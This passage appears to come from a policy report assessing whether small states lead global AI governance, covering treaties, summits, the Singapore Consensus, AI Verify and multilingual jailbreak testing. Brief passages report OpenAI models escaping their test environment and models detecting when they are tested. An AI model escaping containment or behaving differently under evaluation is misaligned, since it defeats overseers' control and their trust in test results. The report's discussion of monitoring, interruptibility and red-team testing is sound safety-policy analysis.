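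Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions must destroy their stocks within eight years and clear contaminated land within ten (Cluster Munition Coalition, 2025). According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, they have got rid of more than a million stored munitions. *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* lists 112 members and reports that they cleared over 100 square kilometres of land in 2024. Human Rights Watch (2026) knows of no confirmed use by any member since 2008.

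Countries outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions still use the weapons. Russia and Ukraine have both fired them in the current war, and the United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, as Human Rights Watch (2025) reported. Humanity & Inclusion cites a 2026 count of 18 countries that make them or reserve the right to. Singapore has not joined the convention, and Lex International (2024) lists it among the producers, although its main arms manufacturer, ST Engineering, said in 2015 that it had stopped making them. The stigma did affect at least one large American company. Textron, the last American manufacturer, ended production in 2016 and complained that the political climate made export approvals hard to get.

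The ban also lost a member on 6 March 2025, when Lithuania's withdrawal took effect. Lithuania borders Russian territory and had never owned cluster munitions, but it decided in 2024 that it might need them. The ICRC said no state had ever left a global humanitarian treaty before. At least 47 countries condemned the move, and Norway's foreign minister called it regrettable, but Lithuania did not reverse it. By early 2026, five countries, including Finland and Estonia, had also left the landmine treaty. Both norms had seemed well settled in Europe until governments there began to fear an invasion.

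### Estonia and the Tallinn Manual

In 2008, a year after the cyberattack on Estonia, the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) opened in Tallinn. It invited legal experts to work out how existing international law applies to cyber operations. Their first *Tallinn Manual*, published in 2013, dealt mainly with war. The second, published in 2017, added peacetime operations and set out 154 rules, and work on a third has begun. The manual is not legally binding, and the CCDCOE stresses that it represents only its authors' views, not those of NATO or any state.

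The Tallinn Manual is named after Estonia's capital, but much of the intellectual leadership came from elsewhere. Michael Schmitt, an American law professor, directed the project, and the experts came from many countries. Estonia hosted the project and gave others a reason to take the subject seriously. It also took a risk of its own in 2019, when President Kersti Kaljulaid said that a state may take countermeasures on behalf of another that has suffered a cyberattack. France rejected this view the same year.

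Governments have since taken up the questions the manual addressed. By early 2026, 17 NATO allies had published national positions on the law of cyberspace, and the EU had adopted a common declaration in November 2024, according to ComplexDiscovery's report on a paper published in Tallinn. Estonia's foreign ministry helped produce a handbook for countries that want to write their own positions, according to the University of Exeter's *New crucial guidance to empower nations to develop legal positions*. Some of those governments would probably have taken a position anyway after years of Russian and Chinese hacking. The manual gave their lawyers common terms and rules to argue over, though it is hard to show that it has deterred any attacker.

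### Malta's "Blockchain Island"

Malta claimed leadership in a new technology mainly to attract business. In July 2018 its parliament passed three laws on blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind cryptocurrencies. They set up a digital innovation authority, allowed it to certify blockchain systems, and required firms dealing in crypto-assets to hold a licence. All three were in force by November. Prime Minister Joseph Muscat promoted the country as the "Blockchain Island", including at the UN General Assembly in September 2018.

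Malta was more successful at publicising its crypto regime than at licensing firms. Binance, one of the largest crypto exchanges, announced in March 2018 that it was moving to Malta, but in February 2020 the financial regulator had to state publicly that it had never authorised the company. Many firms that had started under a transitional exemption never applied for a licence. A few large exchanges came later, including Crypto.com in 2021. EU-wide rules on crypto-assets have since superseded Malta's licensing regime. They regulate similar activities, but the EU had its own reasons to act, above all Facebook's 2019 plan for a private currency. Malta was early, but there is little evidence that others followed its example.

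In June 2021 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, put Malta on its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. The FATF told Malta to make sure that its records of who really owns companies were accurate, to punish those who gave false information, and to make better use of financial intelligence against tax crime and related money laundering. Its action plan did not mention crypto-assets or the 2018 laws, so the published reasons do not support reading the listing as a judgment on the Blockchain Island. The FATF removed Malta from the list a year later. The listing still hurt Malta's efforts to promote itself as a well-regulated base for a risky industry, because that requires a reputation for enforcement.

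### Which conditions hold for AI

Four conditions recur in the other cases, though not every success needed all of them.

| Case | Did a great power want the result? | How long did it take? | Who steered it? | Could outsiders see violations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes, both superpowers from about 1961 | 10 years from Aiken's speech to signature | Ireland, then the superpowers | Often, through test explosions and inspections |
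| Law of the sea | Yes on navigation, no on seabed mining | 15 years from Pardo's speech to the vote | Committee chairs and two presidents | Mostly, because ships are hard to hide |
| Cluster munitions | No | 15 months from the Oslo meeting to the text | Norway and a few allies | Yes, from the debris |
| Tallinn Manual | Yes, the United States in broad terms | About 4 years to the first edition | An American law professor | Seldom, because attackers hide |

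Norway got a treaty without any great power, so their support is not strictly necessary. But the treaty has bound only the countries that joined, and the countries that matter most for frontier AI are the United States and China. Ireland's experience suggests looking for a narrow goal that both already share out of self-interest. Preventing terrorists from getting AI help with biological weapons might qualify. Even so, the NPT was unusually easy for the superpowers to accept because it mostly restrained other countries. A treaty on frontier AI would have to restrain American and Chinese companies, and each government would worry that the other was cheating. They would more easily accept a deal closer to the NPT, in which they kept their models and everyone else promised not to catch up. Small states would then have helped to make their own dependence permanent, which is roughly the objection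 Indian diplomats raised about nuclear technology in the 1960s.

Timing is a worse problem. If governments had begun negotiating a treaty at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and kept to the NPT's pace, they would sign it in 2033. At the pace of the law of the sea negotiations, they would vote on a text in 2038. Negotiating a treaty in fifteen months, as Norway did, would be quick enough to be useful, but Norway saved that time by leaving out the objectors. Any rule tied to a particular kind of model would also need frequent revision, and Treves points out that the law of the sea convention is extremely difficult to amend. Governments have got round this with separate implementing agreements, a method that might suit the AI treaties that several small states proposed in 2026. Even the Tallinn Manual, which needs no ratification, was last updated in 2017.

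Skilled chairs for negotiations are the one thing small states can certainly supply. Singapore has produced at least two, and nothing about AI makes Koh's methods obsolete, but there is no AI negotiation for them to chair. Koh presided for less than two years, but he took over a conference that already had a mandate, a draft and several years of bargaining behind it. The AI summits change host and subject each time, so each host inherits little and has no authority over what comes next.

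Violations of AI rules are harder to see than violations in most of the earlier cases. Anyone can photograph an unexploded bomblet in a field. Outsiders can spot a large data centre and estimate its electricity use, so they might be able to check a limit on computing power, but they cannot tell whether a developer tested its model for dangerous abilities or ignored the results. The public learned how OpenAI's models had escaped from their test environment largely because the company disclosed it. Cyber operations are similarly hard to observe, and the experts in that field produced an interpretation of the law with no inspections to check compliance.

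Private ownership also makes a treaty harder to carry out. Governments owned the nuclear weapons and bought the cluster munitions, so a government that signed a treaty could carry it out. The stigma against cluster munitions affected Textron because its exports needed government approval. Frontier AI developers sell to companies and consumers around the world and need far fewer such approvals. Seabed mining is the closest match to AI because private firms hold the technology and can look for the government that suits them best. The Metals Company had explored the Pacific seabed for years under contracts sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, but neither country could stop it from applying to Washington.

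## Convening scientists and governments

Small states have no treaty negotiation on frontier AI to chair, so they have looked for influence through other meetings. Singapore brings safety researchers together each year, Switzerland and the UAE will host the next two AI summits, and diplomats from several small countries have run the UN's talks on AI.

### How a convener gains influence

A convener influences a meeting through the decisions that must come before an agreed text, starting with which question to discuss, but it cannot give participants orders. People who would refuse to discuss whether governments should license their employers may happily discuss which safety experiments need funding, although their meeting will settle nothing about licensing.

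The convener then chooses whom to invite, which affects the text because the participants have to accept it. Engineers from both OpenAI and Alibaba would agree on a different text than engineers from only one of those companies. A small state probably has an advantage over a great power in attracting people from both countries. An American researcher who attends a Chinese government conference may have to explain the trip at home, and so may a Chinese researcher who goes to Washington, but a trip to Singapore needs less explaining.

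Next, someone has to write a draft, and whoever does so decides what everyone else must argue against. Procedure can add to this advantage. On 17 July 2025 the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, who were leading the talks on the UN's two AI bodies, circulated a fourth revised draft. They put it under "silence procedure" until one o'clock the following afternoon, so delegations had about a day to object before it counted as agreed (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025).

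Finally, the convener can hold another meeting. Nobody is responsible for the document a single meeting produces, but a host that invites the same people back can revise the text and ask what they did about the previous version. Ireland's yearly return to the General Assembly worked this way, although Aiken was asking governments for votes, while most hosts of AI meetings ask their guests only for comments.

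### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has taken all of these steps with the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which scientists first agreed on in 2025. It lists technical problems that researchers should work on to make general-purpose AI safer, and excludes research on AI policy. The organiser is the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that both regulates and promotes the digital economy.

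The first meeting took place on 26 April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. According to *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a planning committee of eight scientists prepared a draft for consultation. Three worked at American universities, two at Tsinghua University in Beijing, two at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and one in Singapore. The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence backed by 33 governments, and on research agendas from Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others. Participants commented over several rounds, in writing and in person. Two of the five writing coordinators were IMDA officials.

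The 2025 edition sorted the research into three areas:

- *Risk assessment* covers ways to measure how likely and how severe a harm is, including secure arrangements that let outside auditors examine a model without anyone stealing it.
- *Development* covers how to specify what a system should do, build it accordingly and verify the result.
- *Control* covers monitoring a system once it is in use and intervening when it misbehaves.

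IMDA's event page for the second meeting, *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, gives three reasons for repeating the exercise: models had improved, companies were about to deploy many more AI agents, and misuse had grown. The meeting took place in May 2026, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list a steering committee of 14, three of them from Singapore. The newcomers included Lee Wan Sie of IMDA, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab. The lead writers came from Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI, an organisation based in Beijing. IMDA supplied two of the seven writing coordinators and four of the seven members of the secretariat. Singapore's officials therefore ran the process while foreign scientists supplied most of the content, so if this is leadership, it is more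 entrepreneurial than intellectual.

In 2025, no contributor listed a large Chinese AI company as an affiliation. In 2026, contributors listed Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A research academy under China's industry ministry also took part that year. Neither year's list includes DeepSeek or any American federal agency.

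In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience a fourth area because incidents were growing and prevention was not enough. It had been a small part of the control area the year before. It covers reporting and responding to incidents, tracing where harmful models came from, and finding out how developers use their most capable models internally before release. Other priorities reflect the year's events. Some models can now detect when they are being tested, which makes the results unreliable, and developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, so their own staff may not fully understand how the oversight works.

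A companion report deals with AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision. It sets out ten principles.

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent has only the permissions its current task needs |
| Traceable identity | Investigators can link an action to a particular agent and to whoever authorised it |
| Auditability | The system keeps logs that nobody can quietly alter |
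| Validated deployment | The operator tests the agent's limits first and widens its use in stages |
| Adversarial resilience | Developers try to attack the agent, its tools and its suppliers' software |
| Multi-agent stability | Operators look for errors that spread or grow as agents interact |
| Runtime assurance | The system detects and contains an agent that drifts outside its authorised behaviour |
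| Interruptibility | People can stop or reverse an action, and the agent cannot prevent them |
| Legibility | People can follow how the agent reached a decision |
| Human oversight | A person reviews risky or irreversible actions |

For each principle, Bengio and colleagues compare official guidance from the United States, China, Singapore, the EU and elsewhere with what developers already do. Least privilege has the broadest support, with American, Chinese and Singaporean bodies all recommending some version of it. Human oversight is more problematic. Anthropic and Perplexity both warn of "approval fatigue", in which users who see too many confirmation prompts start to approve them without reading.

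The comparison is useful to a company that operates in several countries, and it places Singapore's guidance on agents next to that of much larger powers. But it is poor evidence that anyone followed Singapore. Bengio and colleagues looked for practices that governments and companies had adopted independently before the scientists met, and treated the overlap as a sign of convergence.

### What the Consensus leaves out

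Contributors to the Consensus made no commitments, and no laboratory promised to fund a particular line of research, share a test or delay a model. Participants in 2025 spoke for themselves, not for their employers, and Bengio and colleagues describe the 2026 edition as "not a policy document".

The organisers chose this kind of agreement deliberately. Song and colleagues compare safety research to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but share safety information because a crash is bad for both. They call such subjects "areas of mutual interest", and the 2026 edition says that agreeing on them comes at "little to no competitive cost". This is a sensible place for rivals to start, but it also means that the agreement is very weak evidence of their intentions, since a developer that intends to ignore the list can endorse it as easily as one that intends to use it.

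The list also doesn't rank its research objectives, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contributors disagree about how to do so. A funder with a fixed budget needs a ranking, because without one nearly any safety project can count as a priority. The companion report on agents covers agents that malfunction or that people misuse or compromise, but not those that work as built and pursue the wrong goals effectively.

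Bengio and colleagues doubt that a shortage of research is the main problem. They write that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives were not enough to make companies act. If so, the most urgent question is how to change those incentives, which is the kind of policy question Singapore kept off the agenda.

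The Consensus could still matter if it changed what people work on. IMDA officials hope it will, and in *Strengthening global AI Safety* they call it a roadmap and a common language for international collaboration and promise to keep updating it. Good evidence of influence would be a funder citing the Consensus in a call for proposals, or a laboratory moving staff to one of its topics. The second edition would have been a natural place to report such a case, but its executive summary, introduction and conclusion name no funder, laboratory or government that changed its plans because of the first edition.

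One candidate appears in the companion report's references. On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and several other funders announced an effort to expand research on the safety of multi-agent systems, which the Consensus also covers. The announcement came 23 days after the Singapore meeting ended, so the funders must have been planning it beforehand. They may have got the idea from the 2025 edition, but multi-agent safety was already a known topic, so the overlap alone doesn't show that they did.

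### The summits in Switzerland and the UAE

Switzerland will host a larger event. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office, gives the dates as 21 and 22 June 2027 and the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The summit has two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. The second sounds like the original purpose of the summits, but it refers to the use of AI, and developers make many of the decisions that matter most for frontier safety during training, before anyone uses the model.

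The government can still make the theme more specific, since BAKOM describes the framework as open enough to accommodate new developments. Governments, companies and researchers will be able to propose subjects at a series of preparatory events called Road to Geneva. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to lead the work, and she has the best chance of narrowing the theme. Although CERN's member states pay for a shared machine and the summit's participants will own competing ones, Gianotti knows how to get many countries to support a difficult scientific project.

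According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, or roughly 66 centimes per resident. The Council had already announced in *AI Summit 2027* (2026) that the government would pay from its existing budget with help from third parties. Sponsors may not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes. This rule is worth having because the companies with the most money to offer may also be the ones the summit ought to question. But the broad Geneva theme would suit most AI companies even if they had no influence over the agenda.

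The UAE will host the summit after that, in 2028 (Swissinfo, 2026, *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence*). It has some practice, having co-chaired a one-day meeting in Geneva with France for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*). Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, has said that the two countries will work together. Two cooperative hosts in a row could fix the summits' main weakness, that each one starts afresh. Switzerland could ask companies for specific promises in 2027, and the UAE could check on them in 2028. Both governments would have to agree on this before June, and so far Switzerland has announced only its broad priorities.

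### The UN's Global Dialogue

Small states have been involved in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance from the start, though never alone. In November 2024 the president of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica to lead the talks on setting up the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *Artificial Intelligence* credits their leadership with producing a consensus, though the ministry has an interest in praising its own ambassador.

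To reach consensus, the two ambassadors dropped a plan to start work on a General Assembly resolution about AI governance, for adoption before a review of the UN's digital agreement, the Global Digital Compact. The plan was in a draft that the United Nations (2025) published in June, but not in the July draft that the ambassadors put under silence procedure. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* identifies its removal as the main substantive change. Under the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the chairs of the second session only have to seek "common understandings on priority areas". Liefferink and Wurzel would not count the brokers' work as leadership if they simply weakened the text. However, Costa Rica and Spain did get every UN member to accept two new bodies without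 a vote, and a more ambitious draft might have failed.

The president of the UN General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session of the Global Dialogue, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and draft the summary. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists El Salvador and Estonia for 2026, and Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea for 2027. All but South Korea are small states. Ambassadors from small countries are plausible choices when the United States and China would each object to the other in the chair, though the appointment rule itself does not favour them.

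The first session met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. In remarks published by the ITU, Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, had said he hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", alluding to the 1945 conference that produced the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for progress on safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings.

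The chairs' text was more modest. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI promises a great deal for development, if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit, so they need investment and cooperation.
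- Human rights matter throughout an AI system's life, above all in protecting children.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few, if any, governments would disagree with any of this. None of the four points mentions frontier models or loss of control, even though safe and trustworthy AI was one of the session's main themes, probably because governments had other priorities. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that six months of consultations drew over 1,500 written submissions, in which governments ranked capacity-building first while most other groups ranked safety first. El Salvador and Estonia accurately summarised their members' existing priorities, but such a summary does not change what governments do.

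The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which some participants saw the session as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape global AI governance, while others found it abstract. Participants also doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in the autumn unless the United States and China cooperated on particular issues.

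The 2027 chairs have the harder job. One of them is Mutryce Williams, the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a country of about 50,000 people. She will help lead consultations among governments on the "common understandings" before the Global Digital Compact comes up for review. Whatever the governments agree will feed into that review but will not bind anyone. The 2027 session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May, and the General Assembly has not decided whether to hold a third session.

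### Small states talking to each other

Singapore can more credibly claim followers among other small states. In October 2022 it launched Digital FOSS, a branch of the Forum of Small States where officials share their experience of technology policy. Members asked for practical examples, which Singapore and Rwanda compiled in IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024). The playbook acknowledges contributions from 24 countries, including Estonia, Finland and Switzerland.

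The playbook deals mainly with the problems of countries that use AI but do not build it. Members reported that they lacked money, data and trained people, and that their markets were too small to give them a say in how others develop the technology. Much of the advice concerns training and infrastructure. Estonia, for example, described courses that reach a tenth of its public-sector employees each year. One chapter covers governance and safety, but a small ministry with no AI specialists understandably has more pressing concerns than loss of control over AI.

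Some members were frank about what they hoped to gain. Slovakia's ministry wrote that consensus-building makes small states more visible and relevant and opens markets for their businesses. Fiji's ambassador in Geneva called the playbook a valuable guide. This praise shows that the playbook was welcome, but a strategy in Fiji or Timor-Leste that used one of its examples would be stronger evidence of leadership. IMDA described the playbook as a "seed" for discussion, which is fair and claims less than leadership of the global AI debate.

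Rwanda's national policy aims to make the country a global leader in responsible and inclusive AI. In July 2026, President Paul Kagame helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, which has about 44 members, including the leaders of Singapore and Estonia and executives from Nvidia, Google and Anthropic. The commission brings Rwanda together with frontier developers, but its priority is internet access for the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. That goal is worthwhile, though discussing it does not require developers to defend their safety practices.

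### Whether the meetings make AI safer

Critics of convening can point out that all these meetings have produced texts, and that a text does not stop a model from escaping its test environment. Even if the scientists in Singapore agreed on how to make agents interruptible, their employers could still release agents that nobody can interrupt. Meetings may even do some harm if they make governments and companies appear active. A minister who opens a summit on trustworthy AI can present it to voters as progress without having regulated anyone.

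Scientists from rival powers already meet in other settings, so the usual reply that they would not otherwise meet is wrong as stated. Chinese and Western researchers work together on the UN's Scientific Panel, and Shanghai's World AI Conference expected more than 1,400 guests in July 2026. American and Chinese officials both attend large UN meetings.

A narrower and more convincing reply is that few meetings bring employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei together with several governments' testing institutes to revise the same technical draft. The alternatives are also becoming more partisan. Tanner and colleagues describe a Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries, none of them Western, have agreed to establish, and an American-led supply-chain group called Pax Silica, which has 24 signatories. Participants in their discussion worried that the two would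 split AI governance between rival camps. Such a split would make a meeting that both camps still attend more valuable.

Singapore's meeting may prove valuable only later. If Washington and Beijing ever want a narrow agreement, for instance on AI and biological weapons, they will need experts who already know one another and agree on what a dangerous result looks like. The 2026 Consensus includes research on hardware that would let a company or state prove it was keeping a commitment without revealing its secrets. Any treaty that restrains frontier developers would need some similar way to verify compliance. The meeting was therefore reasonable to hold, but a country cannot claim leadership based on an agreement that others may never negotiate.

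If leadership means that others follow, these efforts have not yet shown it, because none has demonstrably led a government to change its rules. Singapore has come closest to attracting the right people. Bringing in Chinese companies in 2026 was a real achievement, but they came to comment on a draft. Costa Rica achieved more than attendance by helping create institutions that all UN members accepted, though those institutions have no power over members or companies.

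The efforts also require little sacrifice from either country. Singapore has spent officials' time, Switzerland will spend a small sum, and both can expect prestige in return. Singapore could risk more by asking every participating laboratory what it had done about the previous year's priorities and publishing the answers. A company with nothing to report might then stay away, which would make the meeting less valuable.

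## Testing AI models and writing technical standards

A small state can also seek influence through technical standards that foreign firms find useful enough to adopt voluntarily. An agency might release a free testing tool and then publish a crosswalk, which matches the tool's requirements to those of a larger system so that companies do not have to repeat work. If enough companies use the tool, a standards body or another government may adopt its methods. Singapore has tried this whole approach with two tools, AI Verify and Project Moonshot.

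### What the tools check

IMDA launched a trial version of AI Verify in May 2022 and published the code a year later. AI Verify combines a checklist with software for technical tests, and the non-profit AI Verify Foundation maintains both. Companies can examine their own systems or bring in an outside tester.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* sets out a checklist covering 11 principles, including transparency, safety, fairness and human oversight. Since May 2025 the checklist has applied to generative AI as well as to older kinds of system. Of its 106 checks, 17 concern safety and only one concerns explainability. Each check gives a process that the company should follow and the evidence it should keep. Under transparency, for example, the company should write a policy on what it tells consumers about its AI, and the evidence is the policy document. An auditor can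 confirm that this document exists without finding out whether the company follows the policy.

The technical tests are narrower and measure fairness, explainability and robustness. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Toolkit* offers them only for traditional models, such as one that scores loan applications. The user loads a saved model and a dataset. According to the foundation's *How It Works*, the software then runs the data through the model and examines the results without inspecting the model's inner workings. A fairness test might compare the model's error rates for men and women.

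The user gets a report that combines charts of the test results with a summary of the completed checklist. A company may call it an AI Verify report only if nobody has modified it, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report*. The report gives no pass or fail mark. *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*, by the American privacy think tank FPF, attributes this to IMDA's hope that testers around the world would work out suitable thresholds for each industry. Such a report poses little risk to companies, but buyers can't treat it as a safety certificate.

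Moonshot tests large language models. It runs benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and helps with red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful answers. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the user enters an access key for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider, and Moonshot sends the questions. Moonshot can therefore test a frontier model, but an ordinary customer's key works only after the developer has put the model on sale.

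### Matching the checks to larger systems

In October 2023 IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a crosswalk between AI Verify and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is voluntary guidance that sorts an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The first item under "govern" is to have clear and effective policies on risk, which the crosswalk matches to checks under eight of AI Verify's 11 principles (NIST, 2023). A company that has completed those checks can reuse the paperwork for the NIST framework. The crosswalk leaves out AI Verify's technical tests because the NIST framework has no equivalent tests.

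The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches AI Verify's checks to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI systems. For example, it links the standard's clauses on staff responsibilities and reporting concerns to the checks on accountability. In May 2025, NIST (2025) added a mapping for its guidance on generative AI, so the cooperation continued after the change of government in Washington.

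The crosswalks don't support an investor's claims in Asia Times that Singapore already leads the world in deciding which AI systems are safe to use, and that a company using AI Verify gains credibility with Singaporean, American and European regulators "in a single audit pass". NIST's framework is voluntary, so there is no American regulator to satisfy, and neither government agrees in the crosswalks to accept the other's audits. Mapping a framework to NIST's also looks more like following than leading, and NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists similar mappings from the University of California, Berkeley, Microsoft and an industry group. FPF reports that IMDA and NIST began working together while NIST was still organising public working groups on its framework, but nothing in its account suggests that NIST changed the framework as a result.

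### Who has taken them up

IMDA consulted companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services when it designed AI Verify. Much less is known about who uses it. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Toolkit* includes endorsements from Singapore Airlines, Dell and the recruitment-software firm X0PA, but IMDA had consulted two of the three on the design. No count of completed AI Verify reports appears to be public. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, recorded 308 bookmarks and 59 copies of Moonshot's code in February 2026. These are modest numbers for a free tool, though companies can use software without publicly bookmarking or copying its code.

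The firmest numbers come from a pilot that began in February 2025. By May, according to the OECD, it had matched 17 organisations deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. In July, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation turned it into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The foundation's case studies cover uses such as recruitment, healthcare and customer service. This work can make an application such as a hospital's chatbot safer, but it doesn't change the underlying model.

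The best evidence that another government has followed Singapore comes from the Netherlands. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *AMT-0005 Add support to run technical tests via AI Verify* records a decision to build AI Verify's tests into the ministry's own software for checking algorithms. Officials liked having ready-made tests to which they could add their own, but they worried that the types of model they could examine would depend on Singapore's software. The record is undated, and it is unclear whether the ministry still runs the tests. The ministry adopted Singapore's code rather than a rule, but it did so because the code was useful, and there is similar evidence for few summit declarations.

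Adoption by ISO would mean more. On 20 April 2026, while Singapore was hosting ISO's AI committee and over 250 experts, the government announced that it had put forward a document on testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind and says it builds on AI Verify. The project had been under way since September 2025, according to DIN, Germany's standards institute. In June 2026 ISO still listed it as under development, and as a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard.

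Singapore's proposal, which the British standards body BSI published for comment as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, cites Moonshot and the Network's joint tests alongside a Japanese guide to red teaming and Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. Because Singapore made the proposal, the mention of Moonshot is not independent praise. The specification would list what testers should cover but would not set numerical requirements, such as a minimum number of prompts. It also covers only systems that take in text and return text, whereas the models that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July did their damage by acting on computers. If ISO's members adopt the specification despite these limits, Singapore will have strong evidence that other countries follow its lead.

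### Singapore's neighbours

Southeast Asia should be the easiest place for Singapore to find followers. In 2024, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) issued a guide to AI governance and ethics with the same four main headings as Singapore's 2020 framework: internal governance, the level of human involvement, operations, and communication with the people affected. ASEAN's 2025 supplement on generative AI uses the same nine topics as Singapore's 2024 framework. This kind of copying counts towards the criterion that other states follow the leader. Singapore's influence on the texts is unsurprising, because it leads ASEAN's working group on AI governance.

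But the ASEAN guides are voluntary, and governments gave up nothing by accepting them, so their own laws are a harder test of Singapore's influence. *Assurance as Infrastructure*, by Lim, a law and computing academic in Singapore, notes that binding AI rules are emerging in parts of the region while Singapore has no immediate plans for a general AI law. Vietnam, for instance, passed an AI law in December 2025. Such governments may share Singapore's vocabulary, but they have not followed its choice to rely on voluntary guidance.

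Lim also warns that proof of testing is "worth little if no one else honours it". If each ASEAN country demands its own audit and label, a company gains little from passing Singapore's. The region's digital trade agreement, which members planned to sign in late 2026, could help them recognise each other's tests, but only if the final text covers AI testing. Its provisions on AI cooperation are non-binding.

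### A test in ten languages

Members of the Network have published three joint testing exercises since November 2024. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the second, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The exercise tested whether a model that is safe in English is also safe in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin or Telugu.

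The full English set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Another 148 concerned privacy, and there were 100 each on violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. The institutes produced over 6,000 new translations, though some languages received only part of the set. Native speakers checked the machine translations. Singapore then used Moonshot to test the prompts on Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A third model and human reviewers both judged whether each answer was acceptable. When the model and the reviewers disagreed, the human verdict counted.

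On average, the reviewers accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but stayed within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of their English results. Results were weakest on jailbreaks, where in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

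The automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers most often in Japanese, on 18.9 per cent of answers, followed by Telugu (15.0), Mandarin (10.6), Farsi (8.9), French (8.3) and Korean (6.7). The rate was no more than 5 per cent in the other four languages. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, which the judge accepted because of the warning. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model explained what the sample would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer, but the human reviewer did not. An institute without speakers of a language could easily overlook such mistakes and think a model safer than it is.

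The figures are rough because the reported results come from a single run per language and most languages had few reviewers. Translation also changed the meaning of some tests. Canada's reviewers, who judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer described an offence because the Canadian copyright expired in 2016.

Governments differ slightly on who led the testing. Vij and colleagues name Singapore, while the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom. Either way, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and wrote the instructions that the other institutes' reviewers used.

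### Testing agents

The third exercise moved from testing chatbots to testing agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that they cared more about how to test agents than how these agents performed. Singapore led the work on data leaks and fraud, and Britain the work on cybersecurity.

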